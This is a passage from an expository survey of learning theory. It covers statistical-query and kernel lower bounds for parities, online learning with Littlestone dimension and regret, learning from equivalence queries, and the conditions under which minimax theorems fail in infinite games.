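If the learner knows the data distribution, the number of queries it needs doesn't depend on p. For ε = 0.1, it first queries the label of every point with probability at least ε²/12, of which there are at most 1,200. A predictor that uses these labels and answers 0 everywhere else may be accurate enough. If not, the target line's remaining points, each with probability below ε²/12, must have a total probability of at least 2ε/3. Two lines share at most one point, so fewer than 20 lines can meet this condition. The learner can list these lines from the distribution and measure the error of each with one query. In total, about 1,220 queries with tolerance 0.00077 are enough.

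Therefore, no single data distribution is hard for lines, and a lower bound that grows with p requires nature to randomise the data distribution together with the target.

Lines are also learnable from noisy labels. If each label is wrong with probability η, on the order of 1/(ε(1 − 2η))² examples are enough for any p, because the learner can try every line through two of its examples and keep the one that fits best. Kearns had asked whether every class learnable with random label noise is also learnable by statistical queries. Lines are a counterexample for learners that must handle all data distributions. Feldman leaves the full question open for learners that know the distribution.

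### Features fixed in advance

Parities are also hard for learners that see every example but can only predict with a weighted sum of fixed features. A feature is a function that assigns a number to each point, and the learner chooses M of them before it sees any labels. Its loss is the average squared difference between prediction and label, so always predicting 0 gives a loss of 1 when the labels are 1 and −1.

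Suppose N possible targets are uncorrelated with each other under the data distribution. The weighted sums of M features form a space of dimension at most M. Let e₁, …, e_M be an orthonormal basis for it. The best weighted sum for predicting a target h has squared error 1 minus the sum of h's squared correlations with the basis functions. Each basis function's squared correlations with the N targets sum to at most 1, again by Parseval's identity. The squared correlations over all targets and basis functions therefore sum to at most M, so the average squared error over the targets is at least 1 − M/N.

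There are N = 161,700 parities of three bits out of 100, all uncorrelated under the uniform distribution on inputs. A learner with 1,000 fixed features has an average squared error of at least 0.994 over these parities, and it needs 145,530 features to bring the average down to 0.1. The general bound for M features is 1 − M/N, and it is exact because a learner that uses M randomly chosen parities as its features has that expected error on every target. In the game where one player chooses the features and the other chooses the target, the value is therefore 1 − M/N, and the uniform distribution over parities is a hard distribution for every M.

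The same bound limits kernel methods, even those that implicitly use infinitely many features. A kernel K(x, x′) measures the similarity of two points, and the learner's predictor is a weighted sum of the similarities K(xᵢ, x) between the new point x and its m training points. The trained predictor therefore lies in a space of dimension at most m. This space depends on the training points but not on their labels, so for any sample the average error over the targets is at least 1 − m/N. With 10,000 examples, the average error is at least 0.938 for any kernel. A learner that checks every 3-bit parity against the data finds the right one with probability above 99% after 24 examples.

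The argument depends on the standard kernel penalty on the Euclidean length of the weight vector. A learner could instead use all 161,700 parities as features and penalise the sum of the absolute weights. Kamath, Montasser and Srebro (2020) point out in *Approximate is Good Enough* that such a learner can learn any finite class as well as a direct search would. But it has to handle every feature explicitly, which kernels are meant to avoid.

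### Random features

People often draw the features at random, for example by giving the first layer of a neural network random weights and leaving them unchanged. The averaging bound still holds, because it holds for each draw. Random features help with a different measure, the dimension complexity. This is the smallest M for which a single map to M features gives every hypothesis in the class a weighted sum with the right sign at every point.

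Kamath and colleagues relax this by allowing random feature maps and a small error. Their probabilistic dimension is the smallest M for which there is a distribution over maps into M features such that, for every target and every data distribution, the best weights have an expected error of at most ε.

The dimension complexity of a class can be exponentially larger than its probabilistic dimension. In one example, hypotheses and points are both strings of n bits, cut into the same number of blocks. The label is −1 if the last block in which the two strings agree has an odd position, and 1 if its position is even or no block agrees. The probabilistic dimension of this class is at most of order n⁴/ε, but its dimension complexity is at least exponential in n^(1/4). A random map can need fewer dimensions because it may fail on each pair of hypothesis and point with small probability, whereas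 a fixed map has to be right on every pair.

The definition allows the weights to depend on the data distribution. Kamath and colleagues also use a stricter version, which draws the features and weights from one joint distribution and requires the probability of a wrong label to be at most ε at every point. On a finite domain the two versions are equal. This follows from the point game, with rules that assign weights to every feature map replacing the predictors.

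If the learner knows the data distribution, even fewer features are enough. There is a finite list of hypotheses such that every target differs from at least one of them on at most a fraction ε of the data, and the length of the list can be bounded using only ε and the VC dimension. The learner uses these hypotheses as features, giving weight 1 to one that is close to the target and 0 to the rest. For one class of VC dimension 2 on n-bit points, on the order of 1/ε² features suffice, while exact representation requires a number of features exponential in n.

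Random projection makes features from a kernel. Suppose the kernel's feature vectors have length at most 1, and a weight vector of length R gives every point an output with the right sign and size at least 1. Projecting onto a random space of order R²·ln(1/η) dimensions keeps the sign right at any given point with probability at least 1 − η. If a single projection has to work for every hypothesis and every point at once, the logarithm of the number of hypothesis-point pairs replaces ln(1/η). With 2³⁰ hypotheses and 2³⁰ points, that logarithm is about 42, compared with 4.6 for η = 0.01.

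Kamath and colleagues prove a general form of the bound for N uncorrelated targets under squared error. With random features, the dimension is at least (1 − 2ε)N, where the loss ε is half the squared error. They also show that any kernel method needs at least as many examples as the probabilistic dimension for the given data distribution, because the m training points are themselves a random choice of m features.

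One application is to single neurons, functions of the form max(0, w·x + b). Approximating all such neurons on Gaussian inputs in n dimensions requires a number of random features exponential in n, even if the neurons' weights grow only polynomially in n. Yehudai and Shamir had proved this only for weighted sums of the features with bounded coefficients.

These bounds imply much less about classification, where only the sign of the output counts. Suppose a weighted sum always has the right sign, but has size 1 at 99% of the points and 1,000 at the rest. Its classification error is zero, but its squared error is 0.988 even after the best rescaling. Kamath and colleagues prove their strongest bound on classification error for the n hypotheses that each copy one bit of the input. These need on the order of n features for any error below 1/2, although their VC dimension is at most log₂ n.

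Proving more would be hard. If an explicit class needed a number of random features superpolynomial in the length of its descriptions, then some explicit function would need depth-two threshold circuits of superpolynomial size. In 2020, the best known lower bound on the size of such circuits was of order n^1.5. So no one had ruled out that polynomially many random features give a small classification error for all parities on n bits under the uniform distribution.

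### Trained neural networks

The fixed-feature bounds apply directly to a neural network in which training changes only the output weights. They also apply approximately to very wide networks in the "kernel regime", where the network remains nearly linear in a fixed set of features throughout training. The bounds alone imply nothing about other networks, whose features change during training.

*Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) gives a simple construction in which k + 1 threshold neurons compute any k-bit parity, so network size is not the obstacle. For a parity of three bits out of 100, four neurons are enough. Each neuron adds up the relevant bits and switches on once the sum reaches its threshold, and the output layer combines the neurons' outputs with alternating signs.

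The remaining question is whether training finds these neurons, and how many examples it needs. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) summarises the known results for parities of k bits out of n. A learner limited to statistical queries needs on the order of nᵏ of them, which corresponds to on the order of n^(k−1) samples. Kou and colleagues matched this in 2024 with a variant of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) that uses only the sign of each gradient, on batches of about n^(k−1) examples. For three bits, this means on the order of n² examples, whereas a kernel method needs on the order of n³. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) trains two-layer networks on 3-bit parities of 100 bits to test ways to shorten the delay between fitting the training data and predicting new data correctly.

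The results above are for uniformly random inputs. Barzilai (2026), in *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features*, proves the first advantage of a trained network over fixed features that holds for every data distribution. The input consists of m blocks of m² bits each, and the label is 1 if at least one block meets its own list of required bit values. Representing this class exactly requires a number of fixed features exponential in m. Barzilai trains a two-layer network with one noisy step on the hidden layer, followed by ordinary SGD on the output weights. For every data distribution, the network reaches a small error in time exponential in only about m^(2/3).

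The hidden step works because the noise makes some neurons respond to only a few examples with label 1. After the step, the input to such a neuron falls by one for each bit value in the new point that none of those examples had. If those examples all met a block's list of requirements, then each requirement the new point fails lowers the input, and sums of such neurons can approximate the test for that block. Few neurons are useful in this way, so the network has to be enormous, which accounts for most of the running time.

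The comparison allows the network to make errors but requires the fixed features to be exact. Random features that were also allowed a small error might need far fewer than the exponential number, as they do in the example of Kamath and colleagues. Patel had already shown in 2026 that a specialised statistical-query algorithm, which is not network training, can learn the same class in time exponential in about m^(2/3).

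Lower bounds for statistical queries are a common benchmark for network training. For example, *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026) derives one for targets that depend on a single sparse direction, using a statistical dimension. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) points out that such bounds do not strictly limit SGD. The lower-bound proofs let an adversary choose each answer within the tolerance, whereas the error in a stochastic gradient comes only from random sampling. A gradient from one example can even reveal the example itself. Abbe and Sandon showed in 2020 that SGD can learn all parities on a network built for the purpose, although standard networks fail at this in experiments. Barzilai and Shamir list other problems, such as estimating the mean of a random matrix, where the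 statistical-query bound is too pessimistic about standard methods.

Some lower bounds apply directly to SGD. Each step of SGD on one example adds a multiple of the input to a neuron's weights. If the gradients carry almost no signal about the target, the weights move roughly like a random walk, and their cosine with any fixed direction stays about 1/√n in n dimensions, or 0.01 for n = 10,000. A network whose output depends on the input only through such weights has no useful information about a target that depends on one unknown direction.

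To make this rigorous, Barzilai and Shamir assume that the inputs have no heavy tails and that a few rare examples do not dominate the gradients. They show that standard SGD on two-layer networks cannot learn certain periodic functions of one direction, a continuous counterpart of parities, in a number of steps polynomial in n. For other functions of one direction, let k be the lowest degree that appears when the target is written as a sum of Hermite polynomials. If k is 2 or more, SGD needs at least about n^(k−1) examples. Earlier proofs of this bound relied on statistical queries or on modified versions of SGD.

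## Learning over many rounds

In the games so far, the learner finished learning before anyone measured its error. Suppose instead that the student stands beside the harbour inspector and calls out "thrown back" or "kept" for every fish, just before the inspector decides. This is an example of online learning. In each round nature presents a point, the learner predicts its label, possibly at random, and nature reveals the true label. There is no data distribution, so nature may choose each fish based on everything that has happened before. The learner's loss is its total number of mistakes.

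### A random branch of the tree

A Littlestone tree gives nature a strategy. In the tree for lengths 1 to 7 from the privacy bound, nature starts at length 4, tosses a fair coin to choose each label, and follows the matching branch. Every branch matches some limit, so the labels never contradict the class. Each prediction is wrong with probability 1/2, whatever the student predicts. If the class has Littlestone dimension d, every learner therefore makes at least d/2 mistakes on average in d rounds. With 1,024 possible limits, the tree has ten levels, so the student makes at least five mistakes on average.

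Nature does not need the coin against a deterministic learner. It knows the prediction in advance and gives the opposite label every time, which forces d mistakes. Nick Littlestone proved in 1988 that some deterministic learner never makes more than d mistakes. His learner keeps the set of hypotheses that fit all labels so far and predicts the label that would leave a set of larger Littlestone dimension. If both labels left a set of dimension d, placing the new point above the two trees of depth d would form a tree of depth d + 1, which contradicts the definition of the dimension. Each mistake therefore lowers the dimension by at least one.

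For randomised learners, this leaves a gap between d/2 and d. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) closes the gap by allowing trees whose branches have different lengths. The best expected number of mistakes is exactly half the expected length of a random branch, maximised over these trees.

For example, suppose the inspector protects exactly one of four species. The Littlestone dimension is 1, because a single "thrown back" identifies the protected species, so the complete tree has one level and forces only half a mistake. Nature does better by presenting the species one at a time and tossing a coin for each, until a coin gives "thrown back" or only one species is left. This takes one round with probability 1/2, two with probability 1/4 and three otherwise, which is 7/4 rounds on average and forces 7/8 of a mistake.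 The student can match this by saying "thrown back" with probability 1/8 for the first species, 1/4 for the second and 1/2 for the third. The expected number of mistakes is then 7/8 if the first species is protected, 1/8 + 3/4 = 7/8 if the second is, and 1/8 + 1/4 + 1/2 = 7/8 if the third or fourth is.

### Labels that no hypothesis fits

If the inspector is erratic and no limit explains every decision, no learner can guarantee few mistakes. Regret instead compares the learner with the best hypothesis in hindsight. It is the learner's expected number of mistakes minus the number that this hypothesis makes on the same rounds.

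Nature again walks down a tree of depth d, but this time it stays at each node for T/d of the T rounds. It labels the same fish by a fair coin toss in each of those rounds, then takes the branch of whichever label came up more often. The learner makes T/2 mistakes on average. Some hypothesis in the class agrees with the majority label at every node on the path, so it errs only on the minority labels. In n coin tosses, the minority count is on average at least √(n/8) below n/2. Summing over the d nodes with n = T/d gives an expected regret of at least √(dT/8).

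With 1,024 limits and 1,000 fish, nature presents each of ten lengths 100 times, and the formula gives a regret of at least 35. The regret under this strategy is about 40, because the student expects 500 mistakes and the best limit makes about 460, an average of 3.98 fewer at each length. A learner that weights every limit, lowers the weights of those that err and predicts from the weights can keep its regret to at most √(T ln(1,024)/2), or about 59.

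In the PAC setting with noisy labels, nature chose a target and the labels were slightly biased toward it. Here the labels are pure noise, with no target, and the best hypothesis beats the learner only because it is chosen after the labels are known.

Shai Ben-David, Dávid Pál and Shai Shalev-Shwartz introduced this lower bound in 2009. *Online Learning with Set-Valued Feedback* (2023) uses the same coin tosses in a game where nature reveals a set of acceptable answers instead of one label. If nature must announce all the points in advance, the next point can't depend on earlier labels, so each level of the tree must use a single point. For two labels, the greatest depth of such a tree is the VC dimension. This is 1 for thresholds, so the bound for the 1,000 fish drops from 35 to 11. *Multiclass Transductive Online Learning* (2024) extends this version to more than two labels.

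The 2009 upper bound had an extra factor of √(log T), and for more than a decade no one knew whether it was necessary. Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues (2021) removed it in *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification*, so the optimal regret is of order √(dT) whenever T is at least d. Filmus and colleagues obtain regret of order √(kd) + d, which depends on the number of mistakes k that the best hypothesis makes instead of on T. If d is 10 and the best limit is wrong about ten fish in 1,000, this gives 20 instead of 100, ignoring constants.

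### Letting nature announce its odds first

The tree argument measures regret against one random process that somebody has thought of. By a theorem of Abernethy, Agarwal and colleagues (2009), in *A Stochastic View of Optimal Regret through Minimax Duality*, the best such process always gives the exact answer. The smallest regret that a learner can guarantee is

max over processes of E[ Σₜ min over predictions of E(lossₜ | past) − min over h of Σₜ lossₜ(h) ].

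The first sum is the expected loss of a learner who knows the probability of each label before predicting it. The second is the loss of the best hypothesis in hindsight.

The proof works backwards from the last round. By then the learner's earlier mistakes are a fixed number, and with two labels the round is a game on a 2 × 2 matrix, with the prediction as the row and the label as the column. By von Neumann's theorem, nature can announce the odds of its label before the learner predicts without changing the game's value. This value depends on the points and labels so far but not on the learner's earlier predictions. Adding it to the payoff of the previous round therefore makes that round a 2 × 2 game too, and the theorem applies again. Repeating this back to the first round gives nature a rule for the odds of each label after every possible history, and this rule defines a random process.

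With two fish and a class of two hypotheses, "throw everything back" and "keep everything", the payoff in the second round is the student's mistake in that round minus the mistakes of the better hypothesis over both fish.

| Second prediction | Second label repeats the first | Second label differs |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the first label | 0 | 0 |
| Switch | 1 | −1 |

In the second round, the student can hold the payoff to 0 by repeating the first label, and nature can guarantee at least 0 by repeating it too, so the round has value 0. The first round is then a plain guess with value 1/2, which makes the student's optimal regret 1/2. Choosing both labels by fair coin flips forces this regret, because the student makes one mistake on average while the better hypothesis averages half a mistake.

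A process can also be very bad for nature. Abernethy and colleagues consider a learner that guesses numbers between 0 and 1, with a loss equal to the distance from the true number. Suppose that, in round t of 100, nature draws the number uniformly between (t − 1)/100 and t/100. A learner who knows this has an expected total loss of 0.25, while the best single guess, about 1/2, has a total loss of about 25, so the regret is about −25. To make regret large, nature has to keep the next label hard to predict while ensuring that some fixed hypothesis does well over all the rounds.

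The minimax equality lets us prove an upper bound on regret by analysing nature's strategies, which the tree argument cannot do. A learner who knows the odds in each round does at least as well, in expectation, as any hypothesis h. On average, its regret is therefore at most the largest difference, over all h, between h's expected loss and its actual loss. Bounding this difference for every process nature might use is enough to bound the optimal regret. *Online Learning via Sequential Complexities* (Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari, 2010) does this by replacing the process with a tree of points and fair-coin labels, which introduces a factor of 2. For two labels, the optimal regret is thus between the regret that the best coin-labelled tree of depth T forces and twice that amount.

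Rakhlin and colleagues used this method to show that a class is learnable without finding a learner for it. If the inspector's limit can be any real number between 0 and 1, the Littlestone dimension is infinite and no learner keeps its regret small. They show that the class becomes learnable if the hypotheses instead fall gradually from 1 to 0 over a strip of fixed width and the loss is the distance between prediction and label. They also bound the regret for multi-layer neural networks with bounded weights, for which they knew of no online algorithm.

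The minimax theorem guarantees that a learner with the stated regret exists, and in principle one could find it by working backwards, as with the two fish. But this requires solving a game for every possible history, and the number of histories multiplies with each round. Later work gave practical methods. For example, *Online Learning with Simple Predictors and a Combinatorial Characterization of Minimax* (Hanneke, Livni and Moran, 2021) constructs a learner that draws each predictor from the class itself and has regret of order √(dT) up to logarithmic factors.

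Nature's announcement also helps when there are more than two labels. *Optimal Multiclass Online Regret with Arbitrary Label Spaces* (Ashkezari and Ben-David, 2026) proves that regret of order √(dT) is achievable for any set of labels, even an infinite one. The proof starts from a finite family of experts, which are prediction rules that work like Littlestone's learner but update in at most d chosen rounds. For every hypothesis h, some expert is wrong in at most d of the rounds where h is right. Weighting the experts by their record gives the bound with the extra logarithm. Removing the logarithm requires several experts that approximate h more and more finely and also behave alike. This is difficult because an expert may be right in many rounds where h is wrong, so two experts that both approximate h can behave very differently.

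If nature announces its odds first, the learner can follow the expert most likely to be right in each round, so an expert can beat the learner only by luck. If h beats the learner, an expert that is right in many more rounds than h would beat the learner by even more, but luck can produce only a limited lead. The experts that approximate h must therefore stay close to it, as the sharper bound requires.

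In a bandit problem, the learner sees only the payoff of the action it took, so each action affects what it knows in later rounds. Swapping the min and max round by round therefore no longer works. But with finitely many actions, rounds and possible payoffs, the whole interaction is a single finite game. Von Neumann's theorem then implies that the lowest worst-case regret a learner can guarantee equals the lowest expected regret it can achieve under the worst prior over payoffs.

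### Proposing a rule and receiving a counterexample

Suppose the student publishes a complete rule, and the inspector responds only by pointing out a fish that the rule gets wrong. Dana Angluin introduced this model, learning from equivalence queries, in 1988. *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (Braverman, Livni and colleagues, 2026) returns to it because developers often deploy a language model, wait for users to flag bad answers and then revise it. In each round the learner proposes a hypothesis h from the class. If h is the target c, the game ends. Otherwise the learner receives a counterexample, a point x where h and c disagree, and its label c(x).

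The learner must propose members of the class. Braverman and colleagues give rankings as one reason: a majority vote over several rankings can place A above B, B above C and C above A, which is not a ranking. This restriction can add many rounds if nature picks counterexamples freely. When the inspector protects one of 100 species, the student must name a species each round, and nature can keep replying that the named species is not protected. Learning then takes 99 rounds, although the class has Littlestone dimension 1.

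Braverman and colleagues limit nature to symmetric counterexamples. The distribution of the counterexample x may depend on the history and on the pair of hypotheses h and c, but it must stay the same when h and c are swapped. Choosing a point of disagreement uniformly at random meets this condition, and so does choosing the first one in some fixed order. In the protected species example, h and c disagree on two species, the one proposed and the one protected. A random counterexample reveals the protected species half the time, and the student finishes in just under three rounds on average.

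The general learner plays a new game in every round. Let V be the set of hypotheses that fit all counterexamples so far, and let d be its Littlestone dimension. The learner picks h from V and nature picks c from V. Payoff(h, c), which the learner tries to minimize, is the probability that the hypotheses in V that agree with c on the counterexample x still have dimension d. If h = c, the payoff is 0.

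For any h and c,

Payoff(h, c) + Payoff(c, h) ≤ 1.

To see this, take any x where c and h disagree. As with Littlestone's learner, the set of hypotheses that agree with c on x and the set that agree with h on x cannot both have dimension d. By symmetry, x has the same distribution in both payoffs, so the payoffs sum to at most 1.

If the learner knew the distribution q from which the target is drawn, it could draw its own proposal from q as well. Averaging the inequality over both draws gives 2·Payoff(q, q) ≤ 1, so the payoff would be at most 1/2. The learner doesn't know q, but since V is finite, von Neumann's theorem guarantees a single distribution over proposals that keeps the payoff at or below 1/2 against every target.

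Each round therefore lowers the dimension with probability at least 1/2. Let E(k) be the worst-case expected number of rounds when the dimension is k. Then E(k) ≤ 1 + E(k)/2 + E(k − 1)/2, which gives E(k) ≤ E(k − 1) + 2. At dimension 0 one hypothesis is left and the learner needs one more round to propose it, so the expected total is at most 2d + 1. The class has to be finite, because no such bound holds with infinitely many species, even though d is 1.

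In the protected-species example with 100 species and random counterexamples, the payoff is 1/2 whenever h and c differ, so naming a species uniformly at random holds the expected payoff to 0.495. If the inspector instead returns the first point of disagreement in alphabetical order, the student should name the last species in the alphabet. Any counterexample is then the protected species, so the payoff is 0. Under the unrestricted inspector, who always returns the species just named, both payoffs in the inequality are 1 and copying achieves only 0.99.

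The minimax strategy is random, but Braverman and colleagues also find a deterministic one for random counterexamples from a known distribution. For each h in V, the learner computes the chance that a fresh point, labelled by h, leaves the dimension unchanged, and proposes the hypothesis with the highest chance. For any target c, points where the proposal and c agree contribute equally to both chances, so the proposal's chance must also be at least as high as c's on the points where they disagree. On those points the two chances sum to at most 1, so c's chance is at most 1/2. It is open whether a deterministic learner can always match the random one against symmetric counterexamples.

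The lower bound uses a Littlestone tree of depth d with one hypothesis fixed for each of its 2ᵈ leaves. Nature draws the target uniformly at random from these hypotheses. Each proposal follows a path down the tree, and the counterexample is the point where this path leaves the target's path. If the paths never separate, the game ends. Swapping the proposal and the target gives the same counterexample. In the tree for lengths 1 to 7, if the student proposes a limit of 6 and the true limit is 7, both limits require throwing back length 4, but only the true limit requires throwing back length 6, so the counterexample is 6.

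The target's path is random, so it follows the proposal's path past the first level with probability 1/2, past the second with probability 1/4, and so on. A round therefore settles at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 levels on average, and every learner needs at least d/2 rounds. For 1,024 limits, the lower bound is 5 rounds and the upper bound is 21. The proof of the lower bound only averages over leaves, whereas the learner's strategy depends on the existence direction of the minimax theorem.

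Users who flag a wrong answer rarely give the correct one, so Braverman and colleagues also study a learner that receives a counterexample x without its correct label. With two labels, this makes no difference, because the correct label must be the one the learner didn't propose. With k > 2 labels, the counterexample alone doesn't determine which hypotheses to discard. The learner therefore keeps a weight for every possible labelling of the counterexamples so far. After each rejection, it drops the labellings that give x the rejected label and shifts weight to the others.

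Progress is now measured by the fall in a potential, defined as 8 ln k times the Littlestone dimension of the hypotheses that fit the true labels, minus the logarithm of the weight on the true labelling. The potential falls because either the dimension drops or the weight grows. If the payoff is the change in potential, any two different hypotheses h and c satisfy Payoff(h, c) + Payoff(c, h) ≤ −1/(6k). As before, copying nature's distribution shows that the learner has a strategy that lowers the potential by at least 1/(12k) per round on average, whatever the target. The potential starts at 8d ln k and can't fall below zero while the game lasts, so the learner needs at most on the order of dk log k rounds.

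Some classes require that many. Let p be a prime, and let every point and every hypothesis be a list of d numbers modulo p. A hypothesis labels a point with the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, modulo p. Two different hypotheses disagree on all but about 1/p of the points, so a random counterexample is almost a uniformly random point and gives at most log₂(p/(p − 1)) bits about the target. For p = 101 and d = 10, that is 0.014 bits. Identifying the target takes 67 bits, so at this rate the learner needs about 4,600 counterexamples. If each counterexample comes with its label, 21 rounds are enough. Braverman and colleagues prove the matching lower bound only for such constructions, and no one has found the right bound for each individual class.

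## Where the theorem fails

The example of the student who proposes rules to the inspector required a finite class, and the random hypothesis that is right at every point required a finite domain or a finite set of predictors. These conditions matter because some games with infinitely many moves have no value.

### Guess the larger number

Alice and Bob each write down a natural number, and the larger number wins. Suppose Alice must first announce the distribution she will draw her number from. Bob can then choose a number so large that she has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching it, so he wins with probability above 0.999. If Bob must announce first, Alice has the same advantage. Mixed strategies remove the advantage of moving second in a finite game, but they don't reduce it at all here.

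In the learning version, the points are 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the target labels all of them 0. For each n, the predictor hₙ labels x as 1 when x ≥ n and 0 otherwise. Under any distribution over points, the probability of drawing n or larger tends to 0 as n grows, so some hₙ has an error as small as we like. For instance, if point x has probability 2⁻ˣ, h₁₁ has error 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001. For any distribution over predictors, the drawn hₙ is wrong at x whenever n ≤ x, and the probability of this tends to 1 as x grows. Every distribution over points therefore has a nearly perfect predictor, even though a predictor drawn from any fixed distribution is almost certain to be wrong at a large enough x.

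So "good on every distribution" no longer implies "good at every point", and boosting fails too. For any weights, a weak learner could return a predictor with error below 1%. But a majority vote of, say, 99 of these predictors equals the 50th of them in order, so it is wrong at every large enough point.

The averaging direction holds, but no distribution over points is hard, so the best lower bound it gives is 0. Every randomized predictor still has a worst-case error of 1.

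If we cut the game off at 100, it has a value, but that value depends on where each player's list stops. With the points 1 to 100 and the predictors h₁ to h₁₀₀, every predictor is wrong at 100, so the value is 1. Adding h₁₀₁, which is right at all 100 points, changes the value to 0.

The theorem can also fail when the numbers are bounded. Suppose the harbour inspector throws back every fish of 50 cm or shorter, while the student considers only rules of the form "throw back everything shorter than a". For any catch, a cut slightly above 50 cm is wrong only about fish between 50 cm and the cut, and their share of the catch tends to 0 as the cut approaches 50 cm. If the student instead draws the cut at random before seeing the catch, and it is above 50 cm with probability p, the student is wrong about a 50 cm fish with probability 1 − p and about a slightly longer fish with probability as close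 to p as we like. The worst-case error is therefore at least 1/2, and tossing a fair coin between cuts at 50 cm and 51 cm achieves 1/2. The student's best error is thus 1/2 when moving first and 0 when moving second.

An ordinary learner can still cut at the shortest fish that the inspector kept, which works with 29 examples on any catch. But no distribution over cuts is right at every length with probability 2/3, although the minimax theorem would give one on a finite domain. Moran and Yehudayoff avoid the problem by playing the point game only on the points of a finite sample.

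### Compactness and continuity

The usual fix is to require that one player's mixed strategies form a compact set, which roughly means that a sequence of them cannot approach a limit outside the set. Suppose nature picks a distribution over points, the student picks a predictor, and c is slightly above the error that the student can guarantee by moving second. Each predictor keeps the error below c against some set of distributions, and together these sets cover every distribution nature could choose. If nature's distributions form a compact set and the error depends on them continuously, finitely many of these sets cover them all, so the student needs only finitely many predictors. By the argument for finite games, one mixture of those predictors keeps the error to at most c against every distribution.

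In the number game, no finite list of predictors is enough, because all of them are wrong at the largest n in the list. Adding a point "infinity" that every hₙ labels 1 makes nature's side compact. Every predictor is then wrong at infinity, so the value is 1. Adding the limit of the predictors instead, which labels everything 0, makes the student's side compact, and the value is 0. Each addition closes the gap but produces a different game.

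Hellmuth Kneser and Ky Fan proved theorems of this type in the early 1950s. In *On General Minimax Theorems* (1958), Sion proved a minimax theorem for payoffs where a mixture of two strategies is never worse than the worse of the two. The ratio that Ben-David and Blais used is one such payoff. Sion notes that when the payoff is concave for one player and convex for the other, compactness and continuity serve only to reduce the problem to the finite case.

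For Sion's wider family, continuity matters more. In his counterexample, each player picks a number between 0 and 1. The minimising player pays 0 by choosing 0 against a number below 1/2, or by choosing 1 against a number of at least 1/2, and pays 1 otherwise. Moving second, this player always pays 0. Moving first, the player always pays 1. Both sets of moves are compact, but the payoff jumps the wrong way at a single point. If choosing 1 against exactly 1/2 cost 1 instead of 0, the maximising player could announce 1/2 and be sure of receiving 1, which closes the gap. (If the players could also randomise, the original game would be matching pennies, with value 1/2.)

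Lower bounds are often simpler to prove when nature is restricted to finitely many of its moves. A lower bound for this smaller game also holds for the full one, so shattered sets and trees of finite depth are enough to prove bounds for infinite classes. But a random predictor that is right at finitely many points may be wrong everywhere else.

Some games need no such conditions because of their loss function. Suppose nature picks a probability distribution P from a fixed set, and a statistician who doesn't know P announces a distribution Q. The statistician's loss is the relative entropy, the sum over outcomes x of P(x) log₂(P(x)/Q(x)), which is the expected number of extra bits needed to encode an outcome using Q when P is true. Haussler proved in *A General Minimax Result for Relative Entropy* (1996) that this game has equal minimax and maximin values for every set of distributions on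 a very general kind of space. The statistician always has an optimal strategy that is a mixture of nature's distributions or a limit of such mixtures.

For example, suppose one inspector throws back every fish and another tosses a fair coin for each. If the statistician forecasts "thrown back" with probability 0.8, the loss is log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32 bits, for either inspector. Nature forces this loss by choosing the first inspector with probability 3/5 and the second with probability 2/5, a mixture under which the chance of "thrown back" is exactly 0.8. The statistician may announce any distribution, unlike the student in the number game, whose class lacks the one predictor needed. The value is infinite if nature may name any natural number with certainty, because a uniform choice among the first N numbers forces an average loss of at least log₂ N bits for every N.

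### Triangles in the matrix

The number game's matrix has a row for each predictor and a column for each point. The entry in row i and column j is 1 when i ≤ j and 0 otherwise, so the 1s fill a triangle. In their work on online learning with simple predictors, Hanneke and colleagues prove that a game with payoffs of 0 and 1 has a value, however many moves the players have, if the triangular submatrices like this one in its matrix have bounded size.

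Their exact theorem also covers subgames, in which the players keep only some of their moves. Treat each row as a hypothesis over the columns, and suppose these hypotheses have finite VC dimension. Then the game and all its subgames have values exactly when the matrix contains no infinite triangle. On an infinite triangle, one side of the minimax equation is 0 and the other is 1, which is the largest possible gap. In the 50 cm example, the gap in the full game is only 1/2, but it grows to 1 if we keep only the cuts and the fish above 50 cm.

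To prove this, suppose that the minimising player pays 0.2 when moving second and 0.8 when moving first. Hanneke and colleagues let the players take turns adding mixed strategies to a list:

- Each new strategy of the minimising player keeps the payoff to at most 0.4 against every move that the opponent has used so far.
- Each new strategy of the maximising player secures at least 0.6 against every move that the minimising player has used so far.

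These strategies exist because the opponent has used only finitely many moves, so von Neumann's theorem applies. Finite VC dimension then lets us replace each mixed strategy with a uniform choice from a list of moves, whose length has the same bound at every stage. The payoffs between any two stages therefore form tables of 0s and 1s of bounded size, so only finitely many tables are possible. By Ramsey's theorem, there is an infinite sequence of stages in which every pair, taken in order, has the same tables. The player whose strategy comes from the later stage does better, so some entry must be 1 when the maximising player's strategy is the later one and 0 when it is the earlier one. Taking this entry's moves from alternate stages gives an infinite triangle.

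A class of Littlestone dimension d contains no triangle with 2^(d+1) rows. For example, eight rows of a triangle give a Littlestone tree of depth 3, just as the eight limits in the privacy bound do, so a class of dimension 2 cannot contain them. Changing the target only swaps the two labels at some points, which doesn't change the depth of any tree. The point game therefore has a value for every class of finite Littlestone dimension, on any domain and for any target.

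Thresholds on an infinite line have VC dimension 1, but they contain an infinite triangle, formed by cuts that approach 50 cm from above and the fish lengths between them. For some classes of infinite Littlestone dimension, the game still has a value. Suppose there are infinitely many harbours, and the nth has n possible fish lengths. The inspector applies a minimum length in one harbour and throws back nothing elsewhere. Binary searches get deeper as n grows, so the Littlestone dimension is infinite. But each hypothesis labels only finitely many points 1, and each point gets the label 1 from only finitely many hypotheses. An infinite triangle would break one of these limits, so the game has a value for every target.

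Hanneke and colleagues use the theorem to build an online learner that predicts with majority votes of hypotheses from the class. The learner assigns weights to many copies of Littlestone's learner, each with its own guess about earlier labels. At each stage, it collects the points on which copies holding nearly all the weight agree. If a majority vote of a few hypotheses matches all these confident labels, the learner predicts with it. Otherwise, the minimax theorem gives a distribution over the confident labels under which every hypothesis in the class has noticeable error. Sampling from this distribution produces a list, with length proportional to the VC dimension, on which every hypothesis disagrees with more than an eighth of the labels. Since the target is in the class, some confident labels are wrong, and the learner can shift its weights without having made a mistake. It makes at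 most a constant times d mistakes, where d is the Littlestone dimension of the class.

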